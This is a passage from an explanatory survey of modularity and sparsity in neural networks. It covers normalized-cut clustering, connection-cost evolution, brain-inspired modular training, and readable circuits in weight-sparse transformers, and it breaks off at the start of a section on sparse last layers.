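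The results also depend on the number of groups. With four, seven or ten groups, nearly all the pruned MLPs had lower n-cuts than their 320 shuffles, but with two groups none did. This is probably because edges only join neighbouring layers, so the algorithm can form two groups by separating the early layers from the late ones. If the surviving weights were all the same size and spread evenly, a cut between the first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of about 0.34. The measured values were 0.31 to 0.33 for both trained and shuffled networks. A low n-cut for two groups may therefore show only that the network has layers.

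Very small groups can also distort the score. If a network were divided into eleven pairs of neurons with no links to the rest and a twelfth group containing everything else, its n-cut would be 0 even if the twelfth group had no modular structure. Filan and colleagues occasionally got n-cuts near zero for this reason when they used an L2 penalty. They retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero, so the L2 averages leave out the most uneven divisions.

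### What the weights leave out

Two networks can compute the same thing and have very different n-cuts. The sparse toy network that scores cats and cars has an n-cut of 0, because no weight joins its two halves. The dense version gives the same scores for every picture, but its best division into two groups has an n-cut of about 0.80. Much of that value comes from routes whose effects cancel, such as the two from wheels to the cat score. The n-cut uses absolute values, so it counts both routes as strong connections.

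If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network's outputs stay the same, but the edge strengths change and the n-cut usually does too. A trained network's n-cut could therefore differ from those of its shuffles partly because of how scale is divided between incoming and outgoing weights. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* calls the definition and measurement of modularity an open problem in its abstract, and instead looks for groups of neurons that function alike.

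The main limitation of the n-cut is that it describes only how the network is connected. The 2020 paper warns that its results give almost no understanding of what the groups do. In his doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) writes that modularity needs some functional relevance to help us understand a network, and reports that only some of the groups he found had it.

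### Later measurements on larger models

Researchers have since applied these methods beyond small classifiers. Zhang used the same n-cut, with twelve groups, on the MLP layers of an image transformer. On average, the n-cut was 0.27 below that of the shuffled versions before pruning and 1.03 below after pruning 90% of the weights.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, came to a less encouraging view of ordinary trained networks. They adapted Filan and colleagues' clustering to a single weight matrix at a time, which rules out cuts between layers further apart, and replaced the n-cut with the share of squared weight that lies inside the groups:

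$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same group}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}.$$

Higher scores are better, and squaring gives strong weights more influence. The four-node network with weights 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.99. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 scored only about 0.6 with two groups, while an arbitrary division into two equal groups would score 0.5. The score fell as the number of groups rose. Golechha and colleagues report similar results for Pythia-70m, a small language model, and call the groups "highly enmeshed".

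Even the 0.6 may overstate how separate the groups are, because an algorithm that picks groups to suit the weights will usually score above an arbitrary division, even on random weights. Running it on shuffled copies of the weights would show how large this effect is. The finding doesn't contradict Filan and colleagues, whose networks were more clustered than shuffled copies but still had most of their edge strength between groups. Golechha and colleagues concluded that people who want separate groups have to train for them.

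## Training pressures that produce modules

Ordinary training leaves most of a network's connection strength between groups of neurons, so some researchers have added a pressure that favours separate parts. The idea comes from biology, where every connection in a brain takes up space and uses energy. A brain may need the least of both when its parts have few links with each other. Researchers have tested this idea in simulated evolution and in networks trained in the usual way.

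### Simulated evolution

*Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (Kashtan and Alon, 2005) explored a different cause of modularity, changing goals. One of its tasks uses a "retina" of eight pixels. The left and right halves may each show a pattern that counts as an object, and a network has to answer a question about both halves. The networks that answer best are copied most often, with random changes.

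In Kashtan and Alon's experiments, networks evolved without modules when the question they had to answer never changed. Modules appeared when the question kept switching between "is there an object on both sides?" and "is there an object on either side?". Both questions require a network to check each side for an object, and they differ only in how it combines the two results. Kashtan and Alon suggest that repeated switching favours networks that are only a few changes away from a good solution to either question, and that these tend to be modular. However, *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* points out that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and does not occur in some types of network.

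Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the task fixed and varied whether selection favored short connections. In 50 trials, selection was based only on accuracy. In another 50, it also favored networks with a smaller sum of squared connection lengths, but it applied this second criterion only a quarter of the time. Each trial had 1,000 small networks and lasted 25,000 generations.

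The modularity measure $Q$ compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network with the same total number of connections. A higher $Q$ means a more modular network.

| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
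| Trials with one node that solves the left half and one that solves the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |

The last row comes from a further experiment with networks that already answered the first question perfectly.

Clune and colleagues suggest that adding a connection cost made the networks more accurate because networks with fewer connections have fewer parameters to tune. They also searched for the best network at each combination of cost and modularity, and found perfect networks across the whole range, including many that were high-cost and not modular. Selection for accuracy alone therefore creates no pressure to move away from high-cost networks. Among the lower-cost perfect networks, modularity rose as cost fell. In later simulations, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*,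 found that a connection cost also leads to a hierarchical arrangement of the modules.

### Brain-inspired modular training

The neurons in a standard neural network have no positions in space, so swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes neither the outputs nor an L1 penalty. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) conjecture in *Seeing is Believing* that this is why artificial networks are less modular than brains. Their method, brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), gives each neuron a position and penalizes long connections.

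1. Place the neurons on a plane, with the layers one above another and the neurons of each layer spread evenly along a line.
2. Train the network with a penalty on each weight that is proportional to both its size and its length.
3. Every so often (every 200 training steps in the main experiments), swap neurons within a layer if this shortens the wiring.

The network minimises

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\Big(\sum d\,|w| + \sum y_*\,|b|\Big), \qquad d = A\,|x - x'| + y_*.$$

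Here $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction error, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the sums run over all weights $w$ and biases $b$. The length $d$ of a connection depends on the distance $y_*$ between layers and on the horizontal positions $x$ and $x'$ of its two neurons, measured from 0 to 1. With $A = 0$, the formula becomes an ordinary L1 penalty. With $A = 2$ and $y_* = 0.1$, the penalty for a weight of 1 is 0.1 if it joins neurons directly above each other and 1.1 if their horizontal positions differ by half the layer's width.

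The algorithm swaps neurons because gradual changes to the weights can get stuck. If an important neuron starts out far from the neurons it connects to, gradually transferring its function to a closer neuron may raise the prediction error along the way. A swap moves the neuron in one step without changing the outputs. It doesn't change the graph either, so it has no direct effect on the normalized cut, but it changes which connections are penalized least from then on. To save time, the algorithm tries swaps only for the neurons with the strongest connections.

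In one experiment, a network had to predict two quantities from four inputs:

$$y_1 = x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4), \qquad y_2 = (x_1 + x_3)^3.$$

BIMT produced a network with two parallel parts, one connected to $x_2$ and $x_4$ and the other to $x_1$ and $x_3$. Someone who didn't know the formulas could see from a drawing of the network that the two outputs share no inputs. The error rose from 0.0058 without BIMT to 0.0074 with it. On two other sets of formulas, the error rose about eightfold and elevenfold, though from very small values, and accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%.

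The evidence for modules in these networks comes largely from drawings of them. The drawings show every weight as a line whose thickness represents its size, and many lines are too thin to see. A network that looks sparse may therefore have few weights of exactly zero.

Separate parts of a network don't always have separate functions. A network that learned to add numbers modulo 59 (where the sum starts again from 0 after 58) developed three parallel branches. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues think that the branches vote on the answer. The three branches are easy to see, but studying just one of them wouldn't explain the network's answers.

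### Recurrent networks and the comparison with plain L1

Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, applied the method to recurrent networks, whose hidden neurons feed their activations back into the network at each time step. They placed 400 hidden neurons on a square grid and trained them on 20 simple tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. The tasks share subtasks, so a network can reuse the same neurons for several of them. The penalty was an ordinary L1 penalty on all weights and biases plus an extra charge for distance between hidden neurons:

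$$\text{L1 of all weights and biases} \; + \; A \sum_{i,j} D_{ij}\,|W_{ij}|,$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight between two hidden neurons and $D_{ij}$ the distance between them. About 100 neurons still mattered after training.

The researchers grouped these neurons by function, according to how much their activity varied in each task, and then checked whether neurons with similar functions were also close together, which they call *anatomical modularity*. One measure was the share of isolated neurons, which have no neighbour from their own functional group. This share was clearly lower in the BIMT network than in 10,000 random rearrangements of its important neurons. Networks trained with plain L1, or with no penalty, looked no different from their random rearrangements.

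This result is expected for plain L1, because without a penalty for distance, a neuron's place on the grid is just a label and nothing in training could bring similar neurons together. The networks trained with L1 may still have contained strongly connected groups that were scattered across the grid. The comparison shows that BIMT produces a readable layout, but not whether L1 produces modules in the graph.

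When Liu and colleagues arranged the neurons on a square grid, BIMT gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than L1, whether they measured sparsity by the number of active neurons or by total wiring length. The second measure favours BIMT, which directly penalises length. The two methods did about equally well when they arranged the neurons in a line or used a harder set of 84 tasks. Penalising distance therefore seems to reduce accuracy no more than L1 does, but it doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

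### Training for a low normalized cut

Filan and colleagues tried to lower the normalized cut directly, without placing neurons in space. The n-cut is hard to penalise because it depends on a division into groups that can change abruptly, so they penalised eigenvalues of $D^{-1}(D - A)$, the matrix from their clustering algorithm, instead. If a graph falls into $k$ unconnected parts, its $k$ smallest eigenvalues are all zero, and small values mean that it is close to doing so. In the four-node network, the second eigenvalue is 0.2 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and 1 when all four weights are 0.5. Eigenvalues change smoothly with the weights as long as no two of them coincide, so training can push them down.

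Eigenvalues take a lot of computation, so Filan and colleagues used small networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and shrank the handwritten digits to 7 × 7 pixels. They penalised the second, third and fourth eigenvalues. The figures are averages over ten networks.

| Penalty | Pruning | n-cut | Average of shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
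| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

The table only partly supports Filan and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty makes networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. Without pruning, accuracy didn't suffer, but the networks had a higher n-cut than their shuffled copies. The penalty had changed the sizes of the weights so that almost any arrangement of them was easy to cut. With pruning, the networks split better than their shuffled copies, and by a wider margin than without the penalty, but the error rate rose from 6.6% to 10.4%.

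Their second method changes only the starting weights. It randomly gives each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplies the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. About nine in ten pairs have different tags, so the average size of the weights stays the same (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 1). In multilayer perceptrons, this lowered the n-cut both in absolute terms and relative to shuffled copies, especially with pruning. Test accuracy didn't fall. A milder version had much less effect in convolutional networks, also without a loss of accuracy.

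The second method takes little compute, but it defines the groups before training begins, so training alone determines whether they develop different functions.

### A sparsity penalty on five tasks at once

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, studied modularity in what neurons do rather than in how they connect. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons to take two seven-digit binary numbers, $a$ and $b$, and compute $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$, each on a separate set of outputs. The network had no built-in modules, only a penalty on the sum of $|w|^\gamma$, with $\gamma$ equal to 0.5, 1 or 2. For $\gamma = 1$, the L1 penalty, they compared strengths of 0, 1, 5 and 10, and in some analyses up to 15.

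To find out what each weight does, they set it to zero and measured how much each of the five results changed. If $p_r$ is the share of a weight's total effect that falls on calculation $r$, its specialisation is

$$z = \frac{\sum_r p_r^2 - 1/5}{1 - 1/5}.$$

A weight that affects only one calculation scores 1, one that affects two equally scores 0.375, and one that affects all five equally scores 0. A layer's score $M$ is the average of its weights' scores, with important weights counting for more. For each calculation, only the top quarter of the layer's weights are included.

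Without a penalty, the median $M$ at the end of training was 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 in the first, second and third layers of weights. With a penalty of strength 1, the second and third layers reached 0.44 and 0.48. At strength 5, the third layer rose from 0.52 after 1,000 epochs to 0.88 after 5,000. The second levelled off at intermediate values, and the first stayed comparatively unspecialised. Increasing the strength to 10 did not raise $M$ further in the third layer.

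Shi and colleagues suggest that early layers compute features used in several calculations, and that later layers transform these features until the tasks are easier to separate. Their mathematical argument holds only for a linear approximation of the network. The network's design also makes the tasks easier to separate in the third layer, which is closest to outputs that are already sorted by task.

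The form of the penalty also mattered. Penalties with $\gamma$ of 0.5 and 1 produced small sets of weights, each able to do one calculation on its own. With $\gamma = 2$, the ridge regression penalty, the sets were larger, less accurate and less specialised in the deeper layers. Shi and colleagues found similar task-specific sets with logic tasks, with pictures of digits and in a small transformer.

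They could also combine the sets without further training. When they passed $a$ and the output of the set for $a+b$ to the set for multiplication, the combination computed $a(a+b)$. At penalty strengths of 5 and 10, it was at least as accurate as the full network. Combining sets also worked without a penalty, but the sets were much larger.

However, the sets were far from exclusive. In runs where one calculation counted five times as much as the others during training, Shi and colleagues compared each set's accuracy on its own calculation with its average accuracy on the other four, both relative to the full network. The difference was about 0.16 to 0.19 in two of the five conditions and much smaller in two others. The sets may be more selective than they look, because Shi and colleagues scored each binary digit separately, so a set could get many digits right in a calculation it couldn't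 do.

### Sparsity without locality or varied tasks

Most of these experiments combine sparsity with something else. Clune and colleagues come closest to isolating it in a version that penalizes only the number of connections. Modularity was still significantly higher than with selection for accuracy alone, so short connections aren't essential. But part of the increase may come from sparsity itself. Among randomly generated networks, Clune and colleagues found that those with lower connection penalties tended to be more modular regardless of performance. The separation of left and right inputs in the main experiment is better evidence of useful modules than $Q$ is, because a random sparse network would be no more likely to split there than elsewhere.

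In networks trained by gradient descent, sparsity alone has done less to make the graph modular. Liu, Gan and Tegmark report that L1 regularisation without the other parts of BIMT produced a fairly sparse but non-modular network, and the L1 networks of Filan and colleagues divided into clusters less cleanly than copies with shuffled weights. Song (2025), in *Pruning Increases Orderedness in Weight-Tied Recurrent Computation*, pruned half the weights of tiny recurrent networks during training to test whether layers would form. Signals flowed somewhat more in one direction, but no layers formed, and the results varied too much for firm conclusions.

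Modularity also depends on the task. On a task that needs all eight pixels together (whether any four are on), Clune and colleagues found that a connection cost still raised modularity, but to a lower level than on the task with two halves. When networks had to solve five unrelated logic problems, those with a connection cost formed separate modules in nearly every trial, while those without one almost never did. A connection cost and changing goals together produced more modularity than either alone. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* describes a similar pattern in simulated gene networks, where sparseness strengthens modularity that other mechanisms produce. Even without a connection cost, recurrent networks become more modular if they learn several tasks instead of one, according to *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain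 Architecture*.

Sparsity seems to work mainly by removing connections that a task doesn't need, which leaves separate modules if the task has separate parts. In the clearest successes, the experimenters knew the parts in advance because they had written the formulas or given each calculation its own outputs. Shi and colleagues leave open whether similar modules would form when the tasks are implicit, as they are for a language model trained only to predict the next token.

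## The case from weight-sparse transformers: small circuits that people can read

A language model trained only to predict the next token has no separate outputs for separate tasks. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who presented their work at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, trained such models with almost all weights at zero. They judged the result by the size of the circuits behind simple behaviours and did not look for clusters in the weights.

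Researchers expected weight-sparse transformers to have small circuits. In a dense transformer, a concept can be spread thinly over hundreds of residual channels because every neuron can read from all of them. A neuron with only a few connections can't, so training should favour solutions that keep each concept in a few channels and use no more neurons for it than necessary.

### Training with a fixed number of connections

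The models follow the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and most have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels. Their training data was Python code written by larger OpenAI models. About 10 billion tokens were deliberately simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion were closer to ordinary code. Gao and colleagues added the simple code hoping that clear circuits would show up even in small models, but they didn't test how much it helped.

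Each training step has two parts.

1. AdamW, a standard training algorithm, adjusts every weight to reduce the prediction error, including the weights that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, the entries with the largest absolute values stay and all others go back to zero. Every matrix keeps the same share of its entries.

Suppose a neuron has four incoming weights, and after the adjustment they are 0.30, −0.02, 0.11 and −0.25. If only the two largest in magnitude are kept, the weights become 0.30, 0, 0 and −0.25. The third weight can still come back later, but it starts from zero each time, so a single adjustment has to make it larger in magnitude than one of the weights that were kept. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method could be better at exploring different patterns of connections.

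The share of weights kept starts at 100%, falls steadily to the target over the first half of training, and then stays there. For the largest and sparsest models, spreading the decline over the first 80% of training worked better. In the sparsest models the target is about one weight in a thousand, so a neuron with 8,000 possible inputs would keep eight on average.

This procedure sets L0 directly, so it doesn't matter that L0 has no gradient for training to follow. Gao and colleagues also tried penalizing a smooth approximation of L0, but this gave slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity. Cutting weights during training also lets the remaining weights adapt after every cut, which is an advantage over pruning a finished network.

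The limit on nonzero weights covers the attention and MLP layers, the biases, and the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors. The researchers can therefore make a model wider without adding nonzero weights, which leaves each neuron with fewer connections. They exempted a dense table that records how likely each token is to follow any given token, because its meaning is obvious and the sparse weights would otherwise have to store the same information.

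The models also have some activation sparsity, which helped up to a point. At each node location, the model keeps only the quarter of the activations with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues also replaced layer normalization with a variant that doesn't subtract the mean, so that zeros in the residual stream stay zero.

### Finding the circuit behind a task

A model trained this way still has far too many connections to read from end to end. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each of which gives the model a piece of Python code and a choice between two continuations. In one, the model must end a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it must choose `enumerate` for a loop with two variables or `range` for a loop with one. The examples come in pairs with opposite answers.

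For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it. Every node $i$ gets a switch $m_i$, which is 1 if the node stays in the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. With $x_i$ for the node's normal activation and $\bar{x}_i$ for its average over the training data, the node's output becomes

$$m_i\,x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i.$$

Every node outside the circuit thus undergoes mean ablation. The switches have the same setting for every example and every token, so a node can't be in the circuit for one piece of code and out of it for another. The search minimises

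$$\text{task loss} + c\,k,$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes in the circuit. The constant $c$ is the smallest improvement in task loss that justifies another node, much like the charge for each term in Ustun and Rudin's scoring systems. Its starting value is 0.0001.

An on/off switch has no slope either, so Gao and colleagues control each switch with an adjustable number. The switch is on when the number is positive and off when it is negative, but when calculating how to change the number, the algorithm treats the switch as if it turned on gradually. After the search, they adjust the size of the circuit until the task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They tune the search settings separately for each model and task, which takes 256 runs.

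Two features of the method affect what counts as a circuit. Before measuring the loss, the researchers rescale and shift the pruned model's final scores, because these are often badly calibrated. They say it's unclear whether this adjustment is justified in general. The search also removes nodes rather than individual edges. It tends to leave a few nodes that hardly matter, so a person has to clean up the result to get a tidy diagram.

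Instead of mean ablation, Gao and colleagues considered *activation patching*, which replaces the activations of nodes outside the circuit with those from the other example in the pair. They found that this made good scores much easier to get, but the circuits were incomplete. In one task, for example, the model has to track a variable's type. The variable's name differs from pair to pair but is the same within each pair, so patching leaves the name in place and the search can drop all the nodes that handle it. Mean ablation erases the name unless the circuit includes those nodes.

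### Sixteen times fewer edges

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with the same pretraining loss, so the two predicted Python code equally well overall. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss. In either model, the researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they wanted by including more edges.

The comparison depends on how well the search works, since a poor search would leave unnecessary nodes in a circuit. Choosing nodes by their importance, as estimated from the slope of the task loss, gave far larger circuits than the learned switches did. If the learned switches worked less well on dense models than on sparse ones, the true gap would be smaller than 16-fold. Tuning the search separately for each model reduces this risk.

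Part of the gap also comes from counting edges. A circuit in which ten channels feed ten neurons has 100 edges in a dense model, because nearly every weight is nonzero. In a sparse model, if each neuron connects to only two of the channels, the circuit has 20 edges but the same number of nodes. Having 16 times fewer edges therefore doesn't mean that 16 times fewer neurons take part in the behaviour.

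For each circuit, the researchers also ran the reverse test, ablating the circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the model intact, and performance on the task collapsed. The small circuit is thus enough for the task when everything else is frozen, and the model can't do the task without it. Together the two tests rule out a circuit made of nodes that the full model never uses for the task, but other nodes may also contribute when they aren't frozen. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, argues that the circuits misrepresent the model's real computations.

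Gao and colleagues compare these results with earlier circuits in language models. Some used whole attention heads as nodes, which leaves the inside of each head unexplained. Others used features from *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that re-express a model's activations so that only a few features are active at once. These circuits could need thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. A third kind was cleaner but described the model's behaviour on only one prompt at a time. In a summary of the work, Gao emphasises that the new circuits go down to single neurons and attention channels, apply to all inputs of a task, and are often small enough to draw on a whiteboard.

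To test whether a person could explain such circuits, the team interpreted three of them by hand, spending about one researcher-day on each. They picked tasks whose circuits looked simple, across two models. The work included removing leftover nodes and checking the description of each node by changing its activation.

### Closing a string

In the first task, the model has to close a string in code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The opening tokens, `("` and `('`, each combine a bracket with a quotation mark. The final circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in four steps.

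1. The embedding of `("` puts a signal in one residual channel (207), and the embedding of `('` puts one in another (205).
2. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to the double-quote signal and another to the single-quote signal. Both neurons write to the same two channels. The "quote detector" channel becomes positive for either kind of quote. The "quote type" channel becomes positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote.
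3. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 uses the quote detector as its key. The last token's query is always about the same positive number, so the head gives most of its attention to the token that opened the string and ignores the text in between.
4. The head's value is the quote type, which it copies to the last token. A positive number there makes `")` more likely, and a negative number makes `')` more likely.

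Of the nine edges, two lead from the embedding channels to the neurons, and four lead from the two neurons to the two channels. One leads to the key, one to the value, and one from the value to the channel that holds the answer. The query needs no edge because a bias sets it to a constant.

A constant only approximates the query. When Gao and colleagues fixed the query at a single number across all the training data, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. A constant therefore avoids about four-fifths of the loss increase caused by zeroing the query over all kinds of code, but it doesn't explain the rest.

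The team also checked whether these nodes mean the same thing outside the task. The channel that receives the answer is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, even on ordinary code. Gao and colleagues chose this example because it is so clean, and say some of the circuit's other nodes have other uses.

### Counting brackets

The second task is to close a list of numbers with `]` if it is flat, or with `]]` if it is a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues describe a circuit with three stages.

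The embedding of an open bracket, `[`, puts a signal in three residual channels. An attention head in layer 2 then adds these three channels together in a single value channel, which serves as an "open bracket detector".

Next, the same head averages the detector over the whole context. Its query is almost zero, so all tokens get nearly the same score and an equal share of the attention. If the context has $n$ tokens, of which $m$ are open brackets, and each bracket gives a detector value of $v$, the head's output is

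$$a = v\,\frac{m}{n}.$$

It writes this number to residual channel 1249. Gao and colleagues call it the nesting depth, since more open brackets give a larger number.

The last stage turns the number into a yes-or-no answer. An attention head in layer 4 uses it as a query. This head has an *attention sink*, an extra learned score that competes with the scores of the real tokens and can absorb attention without passing anything on. With a single real token of score $s$ and a sink of score $t$, the token's share of the attention is

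$$\frac{e^s}{e^s + e^t}.$$

The share is about 2% when $s$ is 4 below $t$ and about 98% when it is 4 above. The head is therefore nearly inactive for flat lists and active for nested ones, where it raises the probability of `]]`.

### Predicting the counter's mistakes

The formula shows that the circuit measures the share of tokens that are open brackets, rather than depth itself. This share is a good guide to depth only if contexts have similar lengths and contain no stray brackets. To see what goes wrong otherwise, suppose, using invented numbers, that $v$ is 1 and the model answers `]]` whenever $a$ is above 0.075.

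| Code before the answer | Open brackets | Tokens | $a$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]`, correct |
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]`, correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]`, wrong |
| Short flat list after a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]`, wrong |

Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit and then found them in the model. In one test, they put a code comment with an unmatched open bracket before a flat list, and the model closed the list with `]]`. In the other, they lengthened nested lists up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, the activation of channel 1249 fell, and the probability of the correct answer fell with it until the model output `]` instead. This happened in the complete, unablated model.

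These predictions are the best evidence that someone has understood the circuit. The search only required the circuit to do well on the task's own examples, and a plausible but mistaken description of it could also have fit those examples. The two failures occur on inputs outside them, and someone who knew only the model's accuracy on the task would have had no reason to try a bracket in a comment.

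Long lists also misled dense models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness isn't specific to sparse training. Dense models may even average their brackets in the same way, in which case the sparse circuit would help explain how they work. But a dense model could fail on long lists for another reason, such as having seen few of them in training, so the shared failure is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

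The drawing of the bracket counter, which has 7 nodes and 4 edges, is also simpler than what the model does. In the full model, layer 3 writes to channel 1249 as well, apparently to amplify the signal from layer 2. Gao and colleagues removed layer 3's contribution and scaled up layer 2's to compensate. To justify this, they replaced the contribution with a fixed multiple of layer 2's signal plus a constant, which raised the loss over all the training data by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. They removed a later MLP layer for similar reasons. They warn that this kind of rescaling can hide superposition if people use it freely, though they consider it harmless here.

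### Tracking a variable's type

The third task needs information from two places in the code. A variable named `current` starts as either an empty set, `set()`, or an empty string, `""`. Many tokens later the name appears again, and the model must follow it with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

The difficulty is that the token `set()` contains no information about which variable it belongs to. A head that looked for the definition of `current` from further down would find the name in one place and the type in another. According to Gao and colleagues, the model solves this in two hops:

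- When the variable is defined, a head in layer 4 that attends to recent tokens copies the name `current` onto the `set()` or `""` token. This token now carries both the type and the name.
- When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query and compares it with the names that tokens carry as keys. It finds the labelled token and copies the type from it to the end of the code, where the model chooses its continuation.

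The same two hops would work for any variable name, but the version of the task the team interpreted always uses `current`. They sketch this circuit only roughly, mainly from inspecting its connections, and call it partly interpretable. OpenAI says more generally that circuits for the harder behaviours are difficult to explain fully, though partial explanations can still predict what the model does.

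### How far the weights can be read without a task

All three explanations started from a task that someone had written. Gao and colleagues would like to do without this step. In principle, a reader could start from a node whose meaning is known and follow its edges through the model to discover circuits that nobody had thought to test for. This is practical only if the nodes have few edges in total, including those that a particular circuit doesn't use, so the researchers counted all the edges connecting each circuit's main components to the rest of the model.

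| | Closing a string | Counting brackets | Tracking a type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main components | 2 neurons, 1 query–key channel, 1 value channel | 6 channels | 4 query–key channels, 3 value channels |
| Edges to the rest of the model | 41 | 283 | 100 |
| Their confidence in the explanation | Confident | Reasonably confident | They believe it |
| Could a reader trace it without the task? | They are optimistic | Probably difficult | Possibly difficult |

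The string-closing components have 41 edges, 9 of which belong to the circuit, so someone who found them without knowing the task would have to sort through all 41. The count of 283 edges for the bracket counter excludes those of 11 attention channels and 48 neurons left out of the simplified account. Including them adds 1,217 edges, for a total of 1,500. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, the public description of the model that contains the bracket and type circuits, lists its size as 0.4 billion parameters, including the zeros.

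Most circuits are also much larger than the one for closing strings. Gao and colleagues plot the average circuit size of their sparse models on an axis marked from 512 to 4,096 edges. These averages come from the automatic search, before any tidying by hand, but tidying alone seems unlikely to reduce a thousand edges to nine. On harder tasks, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions. The three published explanations therefore cover the more readable circuits. The models are also small and narrow for the compute they use, which the researchers put at 100 to 1,000 times that of equally capable dense models.

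*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) is an independent study that used no tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set individual nonzero weights in the MLP layers of four models to zero, one at a time, and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. They gave these passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short rules for when each weight matters, such as "the token is `import` or `from`".

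They tested each rule in two ways. First, they kept the weight on only where the rule applied. If the rule is good, this should recover most of the accuracy that the model loses when the weight is off everywhere. Second, they switched the weight off only where the rule applied, which should recover little of that accuracy. The score is the lower of the share recovered in the first test and one minus the share recovered in the second, and a weight needs at least 0.75 to pass. A rule may apply to at most half of all tokens, so one that picked tokens at random could score no more than about 0.5.

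In the strictest version of the test, a weight's rule had to hold on average over ten samples of text the language model hadn't seen.

| Model | Training data | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | Mixed text | 0.4% |

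The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data and differ only in sparsity, while the other models differ in several ways. Even here, a test of single weights favours the sparse model. A dense matrix has fifty nonzero weights for every one in a 98% sparse matrix of the same size, so each dense weight probably has less effect on its own and leaves less for a rule to describe. The result is good evidence that individual weights are more readable in sparse models, but it doesn't show whether groups of weights in the dense model would have had equally simple rules.

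Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also looked at the two neurons from the string-closing circuit. The rule for the input that carries the double-quote signal scored 0.99, and the rule for the input that carries the single-quote signal scored 0.98. Gao and colleagues had picked out both inputs from the task. The rules for two of the neurons' other inputs scored only 0.00 and 0.34. Another weight in the circuit makes a closing quote less likely while a string is still open. When rules could refer only to the current token, the best one for this weight scored −0.98, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. The score rose to 0.83 when rules could also refer to the eight tokens before it.

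Some of the weights that failed may have a simple role that the rules couldn't express, since the rules can't, for instance, refer to meaning or easily keep track of something over a long passage. Even so, about 85% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model had no rule that passed the strict test. Among the weights with the largest effects on the sparse models' predictions, roughly a quarter passed. A rule that passes shows only where a weight matters, so a reader still has to work out what the weight contributes to the computation there.

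## The case for sparsity in the last layer only

Gao and colleagues had to train their sparse transformers from scratch, so their method can't be applied to existing models. It takes less compute to make only a network's last layer readable and leave the rest as it is. The earlier layers of a typical classifier turn an image or a text into a list of numbers, the *deep features*. The last layer is a linear model that multiplies these by weights to get a score for each class. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) keep the features and replace the last layer with a sparse one.

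### Refitting the last layer

The last layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, uses 2,048 deep features to score the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Every feature affects every score, so the layer has about two million weights. The procedure for replacing this layer has four steps.

1. Freeze the trained network, run the training data through it, and rescale each deep feature to have mean zero and variance one.
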